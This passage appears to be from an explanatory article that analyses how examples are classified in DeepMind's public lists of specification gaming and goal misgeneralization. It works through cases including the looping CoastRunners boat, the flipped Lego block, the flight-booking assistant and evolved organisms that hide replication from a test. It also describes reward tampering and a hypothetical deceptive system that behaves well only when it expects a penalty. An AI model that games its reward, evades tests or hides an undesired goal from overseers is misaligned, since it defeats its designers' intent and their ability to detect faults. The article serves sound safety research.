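# Disputed classifications in the published lists of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization examples

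## The two lists and the distinction they rest on

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization are two kinds of failure in which an AI system competently does something its designers did not want. In specification gaming, the system satisfies the stated objective literally but not the designers' intent. In goal misgeneralization, the system pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though the feedback it received in training was correct. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, keep a public list of examples of each. Some examples are hard to classify, and the difficulty bears on what the two terms mean in practice.

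### How the lists began and who keeps them

Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, announced the gaming list on 2 April 2018 in a blog post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She had merged existing collections by others, including the writer Gwern Branwen and the researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, into one spreadsheet, which began with 30 examples. Anyone can propose an addition through a web form, and Krakovna decides whether it fits the definition of specification gaming or is merely a surprising behaviour or solution. After the first 20 additions, she estimated that she had spent about ten hours on the list in total. By April 2020 it had about 60 examples, according to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the article in which DeepMind presented the idea to a wider public.

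Each row of *Specification Gaming Examples*, a third party's saved copy of the spreadsheet, gives a title, a short description, the original authors and source, and a credit for whoever passed the example on. For several entries, the credit is to an anonymous user of the form. The copy has no column for the date of entry, the curator's reasons or any earlier classification.

The misgeneralization list came four and a half years later. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) announced it on 7 October 2022 in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, together with a research paper. It too is a public spreadsheet open to submissions. Krakovna signed both announcements, and Rohin Shah had earlier contributed several entries to the gaming list. The misgeneralization list has a published definition and a submission form, but Shah and his co-authors did not say in the announcement who rules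 on submissions. The gaming list has a known curator with a stated test.

### Three objectives and the gaps between them

Training repeatedly adjusts an AI system towards whatever its scoring function rates highly. The scoring function can be a reward, fitness measure, loss or human rating. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it the "objective function" and describes it as the part of the learning algorithm that specifies how a model should change as it receives more information. In reinforcement learning, where a system (usually called an agent) learns by trial and error, the scoring function is a reward. In evolutionary methods, it is a fitness measure that determines which candidates survive into the next generation.

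The distinction between the two lists depends on separating three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. The design objective is the scoring function. The revealed objective is the goal that best describes what the system does. If all goes well, the three match.

In specification gaming, there is a gap between the ideal objective and the design objective, which researchers often call outer misalignment. The scoring function rewards behavior the designers did not want, and the system learns that behavior. The learning algorithm may have worked correctly. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone who is only comparing learning algorithms on a set of video games has no reason to mind such an exploit, and may even take it as a good sign, because the algorithm is meant to maximize the score. The exploit becomes a problem when someone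 wants the system to do the intended task.

Goal misgeneralization produces a mismatch between the design objective and the revealed objective, which researchers call inner misalignment. The scoring function gives correct feedback in every training situation, but the feedback is underspecified, meaning that it is compatible with more than one goal, and the system learns a wrong one. As long as the rival goals lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell which one the system has learned. A distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met later, can make them lead to different behaviour. The standard example, retold in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), is a game-playing agent that received reward only for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level, because the two went together in training.

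*More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post that accompanied the 2022 paper, treats any moment at which a system acts as a test and all its previous experience as training. "Later" therefore need not mean a separate test phase after training has ended, and a system that never stops learning can still misgeneralize.

Systems also fail in new situations through capability misgeneralization, in which they no longer act competently towards any goal. For example, a program that steers a boat well on its training courses may drive into the bank on an unfamiliar one. In such cases there is no revealed objective to compare with the others.

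DeepMind now teaches the distinction in a public course. The course announcement, *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*, presents specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as the two ways misaligned goals may arise. In the exercises, *AGI safety course workbook*, Shah and Krakovna sort examples by two yes-or-no questions, which fill the middle columns of the table below. The last column adds the gap between objectives.

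| Failure | Incorrect training data? | Acting competently towards a goal? | Where the gap opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes | Yes | Between ideal and design objective |
| Goal misgeneralization | No | Yes | Between design and revealed objective |
| Capability misgeneralization | No | No | No clear revealed objective |

The workbook has terms for three of the four possible combinations of answers to its two yes-or-no questions. It has no term for a system that had incorrect training data and also acts incompetently. Students can also answer "It depends" when they have too little information. This option is sensible because both questions can be hard to answer from a published description. One requires knowledge of the training data, and the other requires a judgement about whether the behaviour amounts to pursuing a goal at all.

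### The boat race

The clearest case of specification gaming is older than either list. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the goal of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game does not directly reward progress around the course. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed the points would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

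The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

The ideal objective was to finish the race, the design objective was the game's score, and the revealed objective was to keep hitting those targets. The gap is between the first two. There was no distribution shift, because the agent was circling in the same game it had trained on and collecting reward for it. A test on a course with the targets in different places might show whether the agent had learned to pursue points in general or only to circle in that lagoon, but OpenAI reported no such test. The classification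 does not depend on the result, because the reward for circling was already wrong by the designers' own standards.

Even here, the published accounts differ slightly over what the scoring function was. Krakovna and colleagues present the boat race as a case of badly designed reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal so that it learns more easily. They say the extra reward for hitting green blocks changed which strategy was best. OpenAI describes no separate reward for finishing that the targets were supposed to supplement; the researchers used the game's own score as a stand-in for the race. The example is classified the same way on both accounts, but the fix might differ, since the first problem could be fixed by correcting an auxiliary reward and the second by replacing the whole measure.

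### Why the placement matters

If the score is flawed, the remedy is a better score or another way to teach the system what counts as success. In another entry on the gaming list, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. For the boat, OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human ratings of the agent's play, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games.

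None of this helps much when the feedback was already correct. In their 2022 announcement, Shah and colleagues imagine two future systems. One does what its designers intend, while the other has an undesired goal but is clever enough to know that it will be penalised for acting against their wishes. Both behave identically during training, so a specification that rewards only intended behaviour cannot select one over the other. More varied training can help with misgeneralization in general if it includes situations where the rival goals lead to different behaviour and so to different scores. Even that may fail with the deceptive system, which would still behave well wherever it expected a penalty. The remaining options do not rely on the score alone to choose among goals. Shah and colleagues propose mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, and recursive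 evaluation, in which models help people to evaluate other models.

DeepMind's later safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), makes a similar division. It separates the problem of getting good oversight of a system's behaviour, addressed by work on "amplified oversight", from the problem of working out which tasks need that oversight, addressed by work on "robust training". Broadly, a flawed score is a problem with the quality of oversight, and underspecified feedback is a problem with which tasks it covers. Someone who misclassifies a failure is therefore liable to spend effort on the wrong problem.

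A failure can also fall on both sides of the distinction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows that designers may state a goal imperfectly and the system may then generalize badly from what they stated. Improving the score would remove only part of such a failure, and an entry on either list would describe only part of it.

The distinction also depends on how broadly one reads "specification". Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward. Taken literally, this means that an environment in which a wanted and an unwanted goal always earn reward together could count as a badly specified task, so goal misgeneralization could become a variety of specification gaming. They did not draw that conclusion, and they were writing two years before the misgeneralization list existed. Keeping the categories apart requires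 reading "specification" more narrowly, as the scores themselves, and asking whether those were correct.

### Three grades of dispute

Few reclassifications are publicly documented, and there is no well-documented case of an example moving from one list to the other. The format of the gaming list would make such a move hard to trace. A submission that the curator rejected, or a doubt that two researchers settled by email, would normally leave no public record. The evidence consists mostly of remarks, annotations and differences between published accounts, and the weight a doubt deserves depends a good deal on who raised it.

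Doubts raised by an example's own authors or by the lists' curators carry the most weight, because authors can often find out what the trainers rewarded, and curators know what they meant a category to include. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* contains the best-known such doubt, about InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The post also predicts that failures will get harder to sort into the two categories as systems become more complicated. Curators can also have doubts about the definition itself. Krakovna and colleagues concede that unwelcome exploits lie on a spectrum with welcome inventions, such as Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, and that they have no objective way to tell the two apart.

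Outside critics raise other disputes. They have no stake in the original placement, but they usually have to work from published descriptions and may not know what feedback the system received. Some disputes are over a whole class of behaviour, such as reward tampering, which means getting reward by exploiting how the reward is implemented rather than how it was designed. Krakovna and her co-authors treat reward tampering as one of the challenges in solving specification gaming, whereas *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests viewing it as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

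The weakest doubts are those that nobody has published and that arise only because an entry does not seem to fit a written definition. The worry about training environments and the question of what exactly the boat's scoring function was are both of this kind. Such a mismatch may mean that the example is misclassified, or equally that the definition is loosely worded and the people applying it have a narrower rule in mind.

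## The written criteria for each category

### "Clearly hacks"

Krakovna's 2018 announcement of the gaming list expands on the basic idea of behaviour that succeeds literally but misses the designer's intent. Her typical cases were reinforcement learning agents that hack their reward function and evolutionary algorithms that game their fitness function. She called the category "somewhat vague" and said it refers particularly to behaviours that are clearly hacks, not to solutions that are merely suboptimal. She later rejected entries that were only surprising, which in effect added another condition. The shorter definition that Krakovna and colleagues gave in 2020 keeps the literal success and the missed intent but drops the word "hack".

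The condition about suboptimal solutions can be read in two ways. If "suboptimal" means a low score on the system's own reward, the condition only repeats the definition, because a system that scores badly has not gamed its reward. If it means doing the intended task badly, the condition adds a requirement, because some systems score well and also do part of what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Sliding is a hack if the designers wanted the robot to walk, but an ugly gait that works if they only wanted it to cross the floor. Krakovna and colleagues count it as gaming without hesitation, and the classification is in doubt only under the 2018 wording.

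They count it because the robot exploited a bug in the simulator. They argue that the designers misspecified the task by making incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics, and that such assumptions usually concern details the designer never thought about. This stretches the "stated objective" a long way, to include things nobody stated. When the list had reached 50 entries, Krakovna divided the category in two. She called it reward gaming when the designers got the reward function wrong, as in the boat race, and reward tampering when they implemented it incorrectly or left the agent able to interfere with it. Her example of tampering was an agent playing the Atari game Qbert that found a bug worth millions of points. Both agents are on the list, so the distinction sorts entries without excluding any.

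Neither definition requires the system to know what its designers wanted, although the word "gaming" may also suggest such knowledge. One of Krakovna and colleagues' analogies can be read the same way, because a student who copies a classmate's homework knows what the teacher had in mind. Requiring such knowledge would exclude the evolutionary algorithms on the list, which keep whichever candidates score best and contain no representation of what anyone wanted. What the name suggests is therefore not a reason to move an entry to another category.

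### Two settings that score alike

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the research paper that accompanied the misgeneralization list, has a much more technical definition. It starts from a program with adjustable parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives one way of turning inputs into outputs, for example photographs into labels, or an agent's observations into actions. Training picks a setting that does well on the scoring function. Misgeneralization becomes possible when two settings both do well on the training data but behave differently on later data. Which one training finds depends on chance, such as the random starting values, and on inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies of the model and training method to favor some solutions over others.

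So far this covers every failure to generalize, including a program that simply breaks. To pick out the failures that involve a goal, Shah and colleagues need two more definitions:

- A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching the task from scratch. Tuning could mean rewording the prompt or training briefly on a small amount of data.
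- A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if it already does the corresponding task well there, with no tuning.

The definition of capability is offered as provisional, in the hope that someone will find a better one. A train goal is one consistent with the system's behaviour in training, and a test goal is one consistent with its behaviour in the new setting. Several goals can fit the same behaviour, so the behaviour need not reveal a single objective. The system also doesn't need to represent a goal internally or want to pursue one.

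Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. Typically, the model's behaviour in training was consistent with both goals.

Shah and colleagues use "the intended goal" to mean the goal given by the scoring function. Their formal definition therefore has no separate clause requiring correct feedback, because it assumes that the score expresses what the designers wanted. The requirement appears elsewhere in the paper, where they contrast incorrect feedback (gaming) with underspecified feedback (misgeneralization). Someone who applied only the formal definition could count as goal misgeneralization a system that trained on a bad score and then pursued yet another goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows for this mixed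 failure, which would satisfy the formal definition but violate its plain-language summary.

For choosing their examples, Shah and colleagues used a second and more practical set of requirements:

- *Misgeneralization.* Training should make the model behave well in the training setting, and it should then behave badly in the new one without further training.
- *Robust capabilities.* The model should have clear capabilities that it visibly keeps in the new setting.
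- *Attributable goal.* On at least one non-trivial task, the model's score in the new setting should be near-optimal.

These practical requirements are close to the formal definition but do not match it. The second is weaker, since a model can visibly keep some capabilities without having the ones that the intended goal calls for. The third is stronger, because "near-optimal" is a higher standard than doing a task well and because it excludes trivial tasks. An example could meet the practical requirements and fail the formal definition, or the reverse. Nobody seems to have challenged an entry on this ground, but a curator judging a borderline submission would need to know which version applies.

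### Booking a flight

Shah and colleagues include a toy case, simple enough to check by hand, in which every term of the definition has an exact meaning. An assistant books flights for Alice. It describes each flight by its cost, its number of stops, and whether any of it is at night (1 if so, 0 if not). It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and books the flight with the highest total. Alice's real weights are [−1, −5, −3], so she dislikes cost, dislikes night flights more and dislikes stops most of all. The assistant does not know these weights, so it searches for ones that would have led to the choices Alice made on two past occasions, each among three flights.

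Both times, Alice took a non-stop night flight and turned down two flights with a stop. That gives four comparisons, and in each one the chosen flight must score at least as high as the rejected one under the weights. Suppose the assistant settles on [1, −5, 2], which would mean Alice likes expensive flights and flying at night.

| Chosen flight | Rejected flight | Totals with Alice's weights | Totals with the learned weights |
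|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night | Cost 4, one stop, night | −10 against −12 | 9 against 1 |
| Cost 7, non-stop, night | Cost 8, one stop, day | −10 against −13 | 9 against 3 |
| Cost 8, non-stop, night | Cost 5, one stop, night | −11 against −13 | 10 against 2 |
| Cost 8, non-stop, night | Cost 7, one stop, day | −11 against −12 | 10 against 2 |

Both sets of weights pass all four comparisons, so both get a perfect score in training. They pass because every comparison in the table is between a non-stop flight and one with a stop, and both sets penalize a stop by 5. Alice never had to choose between two non-stop flights, so her choices reveal very little about how she feels about money or darkness.

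Now suppose Alice has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 9. Her own weights give the day flight a score of −4 and the night flight −12. The learned weights give them 4 and 11, so the assistant books the more expensive night flight. In Shah and colleagues' own test case, the assistant also picks the worst available flight by Alice's standards.

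The assistant meets the formal definition. Its behaviour in the new choice fits the wrong weights, not the intended ones. It can also do what Alice wants, if "quick tuning" includes typing in new weights by hand. Shah and colleagues call the question of what should count as quick tuning "thorny" and adopt this answer only for the sake of the example. On the same assumption, the assistant could immediately learn to always pick the most expensive flight, but it could not learn to pick by any feature its three numbers leave out.

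The feedback in this example is correct by construction, because the scoring function is the share of the assistant's choices that agree with Alice's true preferences. Real training has no such formula to check the score against, so whoever classifies a failure has to decide from other evidence whether the feedback was correct.

### Measuring whether a system has a goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a second formal definition, which differs in substance from DeepMind's definition of the same year. Under this definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a system earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour there looks more like that of an "agent", which is optimizing for something, than that of a "device", which follows a fixed rule.

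To compare the two explanations, they ask how probable each makes the path that the system actually took. For the agent explanation, they consider many possible objectives, each with a prior probability:

P(path | agent) = the sum, over objectives R, of P(path | R) × prior(R)

A common choice is to let P(path | R) grow exponentially with the reward the path would earn under R, so that paths that serve an objective well are much more likely than paths that do not. The device explanation has the same form but sums over fixed rules instead of objectives, and the probability of a path given a rule is how often the rule would produce it. If P(path | agent) is larger than P(path | device) on average over the system's paths, and the reward is low, the failure is goal misgeneralization. The same calculation shows which objectives best explain the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues carried it out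 in a small grid environment.

Langosco and colleagues' definition has no condition about what else the system could have done. Shah and colleagues noticed this and deliberately added the condition that the model must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, they would call the failure one of capability. Suppose a robot learned to pick ripe tomatoes in a greenhouse where the ripe ones were also the largest. In a dim shed, its camera cannot register colour. It keeps picking efficiently by size and fills the crate with large green tomatoes, and no brief retraining would let it tell ripe from unripe in that light. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralization because the robot is plainly optimizing for something and earning little reward, but under Shah and colleagues' definition it is a capability failure.

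Shah and colleagues defend their extra condition as a more precise description of the situations they worry about. But the usual reason for worrying about misgeneralized goals, which Langosco and colleagues also give, is that a competent system can do more damage than a broken one. That reason applies fully to the tomato robot, even though a robot that could have done the right thing and did not is a more striking case. The extra condition also takes more work to check, because it requires a retraining experiment, whereas an observer can judge whether behaviour is goal-directed from recordings alone.

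The two definitions also differ in scope. Langosco and colleagues limit theirs to reinforcement learning, where capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works and a goal corresponds to the reward. They doubt that one can cleanly separate capability from goals in supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Shah and colleagues apply their definition to any learning system, so an image classifier that relies on the wrong feature can count as goal misgeneralization under their definition but not under Langosco and colleagues' definition.

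Langosco and colleagues also distinguish goal misgeneralization from gaming by how the unintended behaviour scores on the training reward. It scores highly when the designers have misspecified the objective, and poorly when the system is pursuing a different goal. The score is enough to classify cases like the boat in the lagoon, which outscored human players, and the agent that runs past the coin, which gets no reward for doing so.

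### Renaming the examples

The experiments behind that paper are older than the term. In June 2021, jbkjr and Langosco presented four demonstrations by a group from AI Safety Camp, a research programme, in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. They used "capability robustness failure" for a system that stops taking useful actions in a new environment, and "objective robustness failure" for one that keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong objective. Their leading example was the agent that missed the coin.

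Rohin Shah commented under the post that he was glad to finally have real examples. He especially liked the coin example because it showed particularly clearly that the capabilities were robust but the objective was not. The final version of the paper credits him with proposing the term "goal misgeneralization", and a footnote gives the old name. DeepMind's October 2022 paper, with Shah as joint first author, also used the new term.

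This is the best-documented change of label, but it did not reclassify any example that had been called gaming. jbkjr and Langosco had already treated their examples as distinct from gaming. They hoped the demonstrations would draw attention to inner alignment, as the boat race had done for flawed rewards. The quick test by score also predates the renaming, in nearly the same words. The treatment of goals did change. The 2021 work relied on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as if it had aims, and left a formal definition for later. The comparison of agents with devices was added when David Krueger joined the project after the first preprint.

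The earlier version of the paper also warns that a scheme that is better grounded in theory or better fits the problems that occur in practice might replace the distinction between objective and capability failures.

### How closely the goals must agree in training

Underspecified feedback is supposed to fit several goals equally well, but the written definitions differ on how close to equal the fit must be. Langosco and colleagues require only a proxy, a stand-in goal that correlates with the intended objective in training and diverges from it later. Shah and colleagues require that two settings of the model's parameters both perform well in training.

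Later formal work is stricter. *CoinRun* (2023) defines the failure as a system that behaves like a maximizer of the wrong reward in both training and test, when a maximizer of the true reward would behave the same way in training but not in test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead classifies the individual levels of a game. In a "non-distinguishing" level, every way of optimally pursuing the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so the level can never provide a training signal against the proxy. A maze with cheese in the corner is such a level if the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the corner. If the cheese is somewhere else, some ways of pursuing the proxy come at the expense of the true goal.

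Some of the best-known examples may not meet the strict standard. One of Langosco and colleagues' agents was rewarded for opening chests and learned to hoard keys, which earned high reward in training because keys were scarce. Hoarding keys was a good strategy there but not clearly the best one, and Langosco and colleagues distinguish this example from those with a perfect proxy. Shah and colleagues similarly concede that the training of their agent that collects too many shields contained the information needed to tell the right goal from the wrong one. They hold that an example still qualifies if an agent with the wrong goal would perform well in training. On that view, underspecification is a matter of degree, and nobody has specified how much evidence against the wrong goal the training feedback may contain before the failure counts as ordinary, incomplete learning.

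### The two questions as a procedure

In DeepMind's course workbook, Shah and Krakovna reduce these criteria to two questions. The student first asks whether the training data was incorrect, then whether the system is acting competently towards a goal.

The procedure leaves out several written conditions. It has no question about whether the situation was new or whether the system had behaved well in training, so a system that failed to learn its task from good data would be classified as a capability misgeneralization, although it had nothing to generalize. That is a small fault in an exercise about trained systems, but the missing condition on capability is more important. Shah and Krakovna do not ask whether the system could have pursued the intended goal, so their table puts the tomato robot under goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues would put it there too, but the criteria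 in Shah's own paper would not. Neither Shah and Krakovna nor any critic mentions the discrepancy, which appears only when one applies both the procedure and the paper to the same case.

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "incorrect". Shah and colleagues write that in specification gaming the feedback from the scoring function is incorrect in some way, and explain in brackets that the optimal behaviour for this function is undesirable. These claims differ because the feedback consists of the scores the system received, while the optimal behaviour depends on the whole function, including scores the system never received. In reinforcement learning, they note, the training data is typically a record of the steps the system took and the rewards that followed.

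Suppose the boat had never found the lagoon in training and had learned to score by racing round the course. None of its rewards would have encouraged anything the designers disliked, but going in circles would still have earned the highest score. If the boat later found the lagoon and stayed there, someone who checked the training record would find correct data and call the behavior goal misgeneralization. Someone who examined the scoring function would call it specification gaming, as would anyone using Langosco and colleagues' quick test, because the boat would be scoring highly. The case is hypothetical and no published dispute depends on it, but it shows that the written criteria allow two answers to the first question.

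Correctness also depends on what the designers wanted, and sometimes they have not decided. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem. Langosco and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralization only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". More data about the agent could not settle the classification, because it depends on whether they cared about colour or shape, and the training reward was correct in either case.

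Other writers have moved the boundary by using different words. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* attributes misgeneralized goals to training on limited data and says misspecified goals often result from "under-specification". Shah and colleagues use "underspecified" for misgeneralization instead. The two uses are compatible, since a designer can leave something out of a goal and training data can fit several goals, but a reader who sorts by the word alone will get the wrong category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes misspecification as a developer or user giving the model a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. A user gives instructions after training, so a flawed instruction would not appear in the training data. The report describes misgeneralization as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data, with no condition about competence,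 so its description could cover many failures that Shah and Krakovna would put in their third category.

The second question, about competence, also requires judgement. Shah and Krakovna leave it to the student. The formal definitions require judgement too, though less visibly. Langosco and colleagues must choose how probable each objective and each fixed rule is before they see any behaviour, and a different choice can change a system's classification from device to agent. Shah and colleagues must decide which tasks are trivial. When they turned one agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of its map, and they classed this as a failure of capability. But the agent was doing very well at staying near the top of the map. Its behaviour avoids being classed as goal misgeneralization only because the definition requires a non-trivial task, and they give no rule for deciding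 when a task is trivial.

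## What the published versions of the lists include, annotate and leave out

The definition of specification gaming leaves much to Krakovna's judgement, and the entries she accepted show how she used it. *Specification Gaming Examples*, the saved copy of her spreadsheet, has 62 entries. The copy probably dates from October 2022 or later, because its header links to the misgeneralization list. The oldest original source is from 1983, and the only one later than 2019 is a 2021 paper in which a simulated running robot caused an overflow error in its simulator. The list already had about 60 entries in April 2020, so it had grown very little by the time someone copied it.

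### What the systems exploited

The spreadsheet has no column for the type of failure, so the counts below are grouped by what each system exploited, as far as the short descriptions show.

| What the system exploited | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A score or set of rules that worked as written | 28 | A Roomba with a reward for speed and a penalty for hitting its bumpers drove backwards, because it has no bumpers behind |
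| A bug in a simulator, game or other program | 21 | Simulated creatures twitched to build up errors in the simulator's physics, which carried them along at unrealistic speeds |
| A learned model, or the judgement of a human evaluator | 8 | A robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it seemed to grasp it |
| A quirk of hardware or data | 5 | A circuit that should have generated its own oscillating signal picked up radio signals from nearby computers |

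Some of these placements are guesses. In one evolution game, creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves until the programmer stopped it. The cause could have been a coding mistake or a deliberate rule with an unforeseen consequence, and the description does not make clear which. The example is in the first row here, but it would fit equally well in the second.

In fewer than half of the entries, the problem is that someone chose the wrong thing to measure, as in the most familiar examples, such as the boat race and the flipped Lego block. Moving a few entries would not change the overall picture. In many of the others, the designers chose a sensible measure, such as how far a creature travels, but there was a fault in the simulated world or in the program that computed the score. The list therefore uses "stated objective" to mean whatever the computer rewarded, including the effects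 of mistakes that nobody would have stated as an objective.

### A bug that may be a feature

Only one description includes a doubt about its own entry. An agent playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* learned to make a key reappear, apparently by exploiting a flaw in the emulator, the program that runs the old game on a modern computer. The description includes a bracketed note that this may be an intentional feature of the game, with a link to a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, so outsiders seem to have raised the doubt. Krakovna, who edits the descriptions, kept both the note and the entry.

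The note raises the question of whether gaming requires a bug. Under the written definition it does not, because the definition depends on what the people who trained the agent wanted, not on what the game's programmers intended. In the boat race, the standard example of gaming, the targets in the lagoon reappeared as the game's makers had arranged. In another entry, an agent playing video pinball nudges the table so that the ball rolls back and forth over a high-scoring switch. Nudging is a normal part of pinball, and the agent stays within the limit at which the game declares a "tilt".

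But bugs are useful evidence about intent. Researchers rarely want an agent to rely on a programming error, whereas an agent that uses a game's intended features may just be playing well. If the reappearing key is a feature, and the researchers wanted a high score at *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent seems to have done what they intended. The entry would then fail the definition for that reason, and the absence of a bug would only be evidence for it.

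In other entries, it is unclear whose intent counts, although nobody seems to have challenged them. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built, won a fleet-design competition two years in a row by exploiting loopholes in the rules. One of its tricks was to spend the whole budget on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. Lenat presumably entered to win, so his program did what he wanted, and any intent it thwarted was that of the people who wrote the rules. The same goes for a program in a student tic-tac-toe tournament on an unlimited board, which opened with moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. These entries belong on the list only if "the designer's intent" includes the intent of whoever designed the contest.

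### Failures without an exploit

An entry called "Text generator" concerns an OpenAI language model that produced obscene text because of an error in its training code. Ziegler and colleagues explained that a change to the code had reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying too far from natural language.

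The two errors could combine as follows. Suppose *r* is the reward for a text's content, *K* measures how far the text strays from natural language, and *β* is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for straying. The intended score is *r* − *βK*. If the only error had been to reverse the sign of the whole score, the model would have maximized −*r* + *βK*, which rewards both bad content and gibberish. If the code also had the wrong sign in front of the penalty, the score would have been −(*r* + *βK*), or −*r* − *βK*. This still penalizes gibberish, which would explain why the model learned to write fluent text with the worst possible content.

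The entry fits the definition in that the model scored very well and did the opposite of what the designers wanted. It also passes the two-question test in DeepMind's course workbook, because the training data was incorrect and the model was competent. But the model did not find a loophole. Any successful training method would have produced much the same result, because the score directly rewarded that behaviour. The entry looks doubtful under Krakovna's 2018 wording, which limited the category to behaviours that are "clearly hacks". Keeping it implies that literally satisfying a wrong score is enough to qualify, however the score came to be wrong. This doubt comes only from comparing the entry with the written criteria, and no critic has published it.

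One entry describes *Elite Dangerous*, a video game about space travel in which computer-controlled characters began attacking players with extremely powerful weapons. The entry quotes an explanation that a networking fault had probably let the characters merge the properties of different weapons. It cites a news report from the gaming site Kotaku as its original source.

It is unclear whether the *Elite Dangerous* example had a stated objective at all. The description mentions no reward or other scoring function, and no training process that could have favoured the merged weapons. Computer opponents often follow hand-written rules, so the characters may have used whatever weapons the faulty software gave them. The tic-tac-toe program also depended on a software failure, but evolution kept it because crashing opponents won games. Unless something similar happened in *Elite Dangerous*, the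 entry describes an ordinary software fault. It is probably the weakest entry on the list, though again the objection follows from the definition and not from any published criticism.

### How evolution researchers grouped the same stories

Many of the list's older examples also appear in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which has its own categories. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers in evolutionary computing and artificial life for stories about surprising results. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, with the contributors as co-authors. Many of the accounts are therefore first-hand, and the people who ran an experiment often had a say in how the collection presented it.

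The anecdotes fell roughly into four groups. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers cases where the experimenters asked for something other than what they thought they were asking for. "Unintended debugging" covers exploits of unknown faults in software or hardware. The third group contains legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, and the fourth contains results that resemble biology. At least 17 entries on the gaming list correspond to anecdotes in the first three groups.

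| Group in Lehman and colleagues | Corresponding entries on the gaming list |
|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | Falling creatures; pole-vaulting creatures; two program repairs; mushrooms; organisms that "play dumb"; superimposed carbon atoms |
| Unintended debugging | Three exploits by simulated creatures (twitching, clapping, floor collisions); tic-tac-toe; aircraft landing; walking up walls; two Qbert exploits; disabled gripper |
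| Legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations | Circuit with a disconnected logic gate |

Judging by the table, Krakovna's rule against merely surprising solutions seems to have had a real effect. Lehman and colleagues describe several legitimate surprises that are absent from the saved copy, including a digital organism that learned to count its steps so that it could stop exactly at the end of a trail of food. But the rule doesn't explain every omission. The copy also leaves out two clear examples of specification gaming: an evolved optical system that met its formal specifications with a lens more than 20 metres thick, and a program-repair run that got round a limit on processor use by producing programs that slept forever. An example's absence is therefore poor evidence that Krakovna thought it failed the definition.

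Lehman and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of selection in digital evolution. In the first, researchers write a fitness function that expresses their goal. In the second, organisms compete for limited resources with no target outcome and no explicit fitness function, as in nature. Some entries on the gaming list come from systems of the second kind. In one artificial world, staying alive required energy but giving birth did not, so a species evolved to sit still, mate and eat its young. To call this specification gaming, one must treat the rules of the world as the stated objective and suppose that the programmer wanted the organisms to live differently. The organisms that played dumb are easier to classify, because they satisfied a stated criterion while defeating its intent. They lived in a similar world, but the researcher, Charles Ofria, had added a test to eliminate any mutant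 that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever they recognized the test's inputs.

### Solutions that worked

The two collections differ most clearly on the circuit in the last row of the table. Adrian Thompson used evolution to configure a chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, the circuit did so perfectly. Some of its parts had no connection to the main circuit, yet it worked less well when he disabled them. It functioned only on that chip and at the laboratory's temperature.

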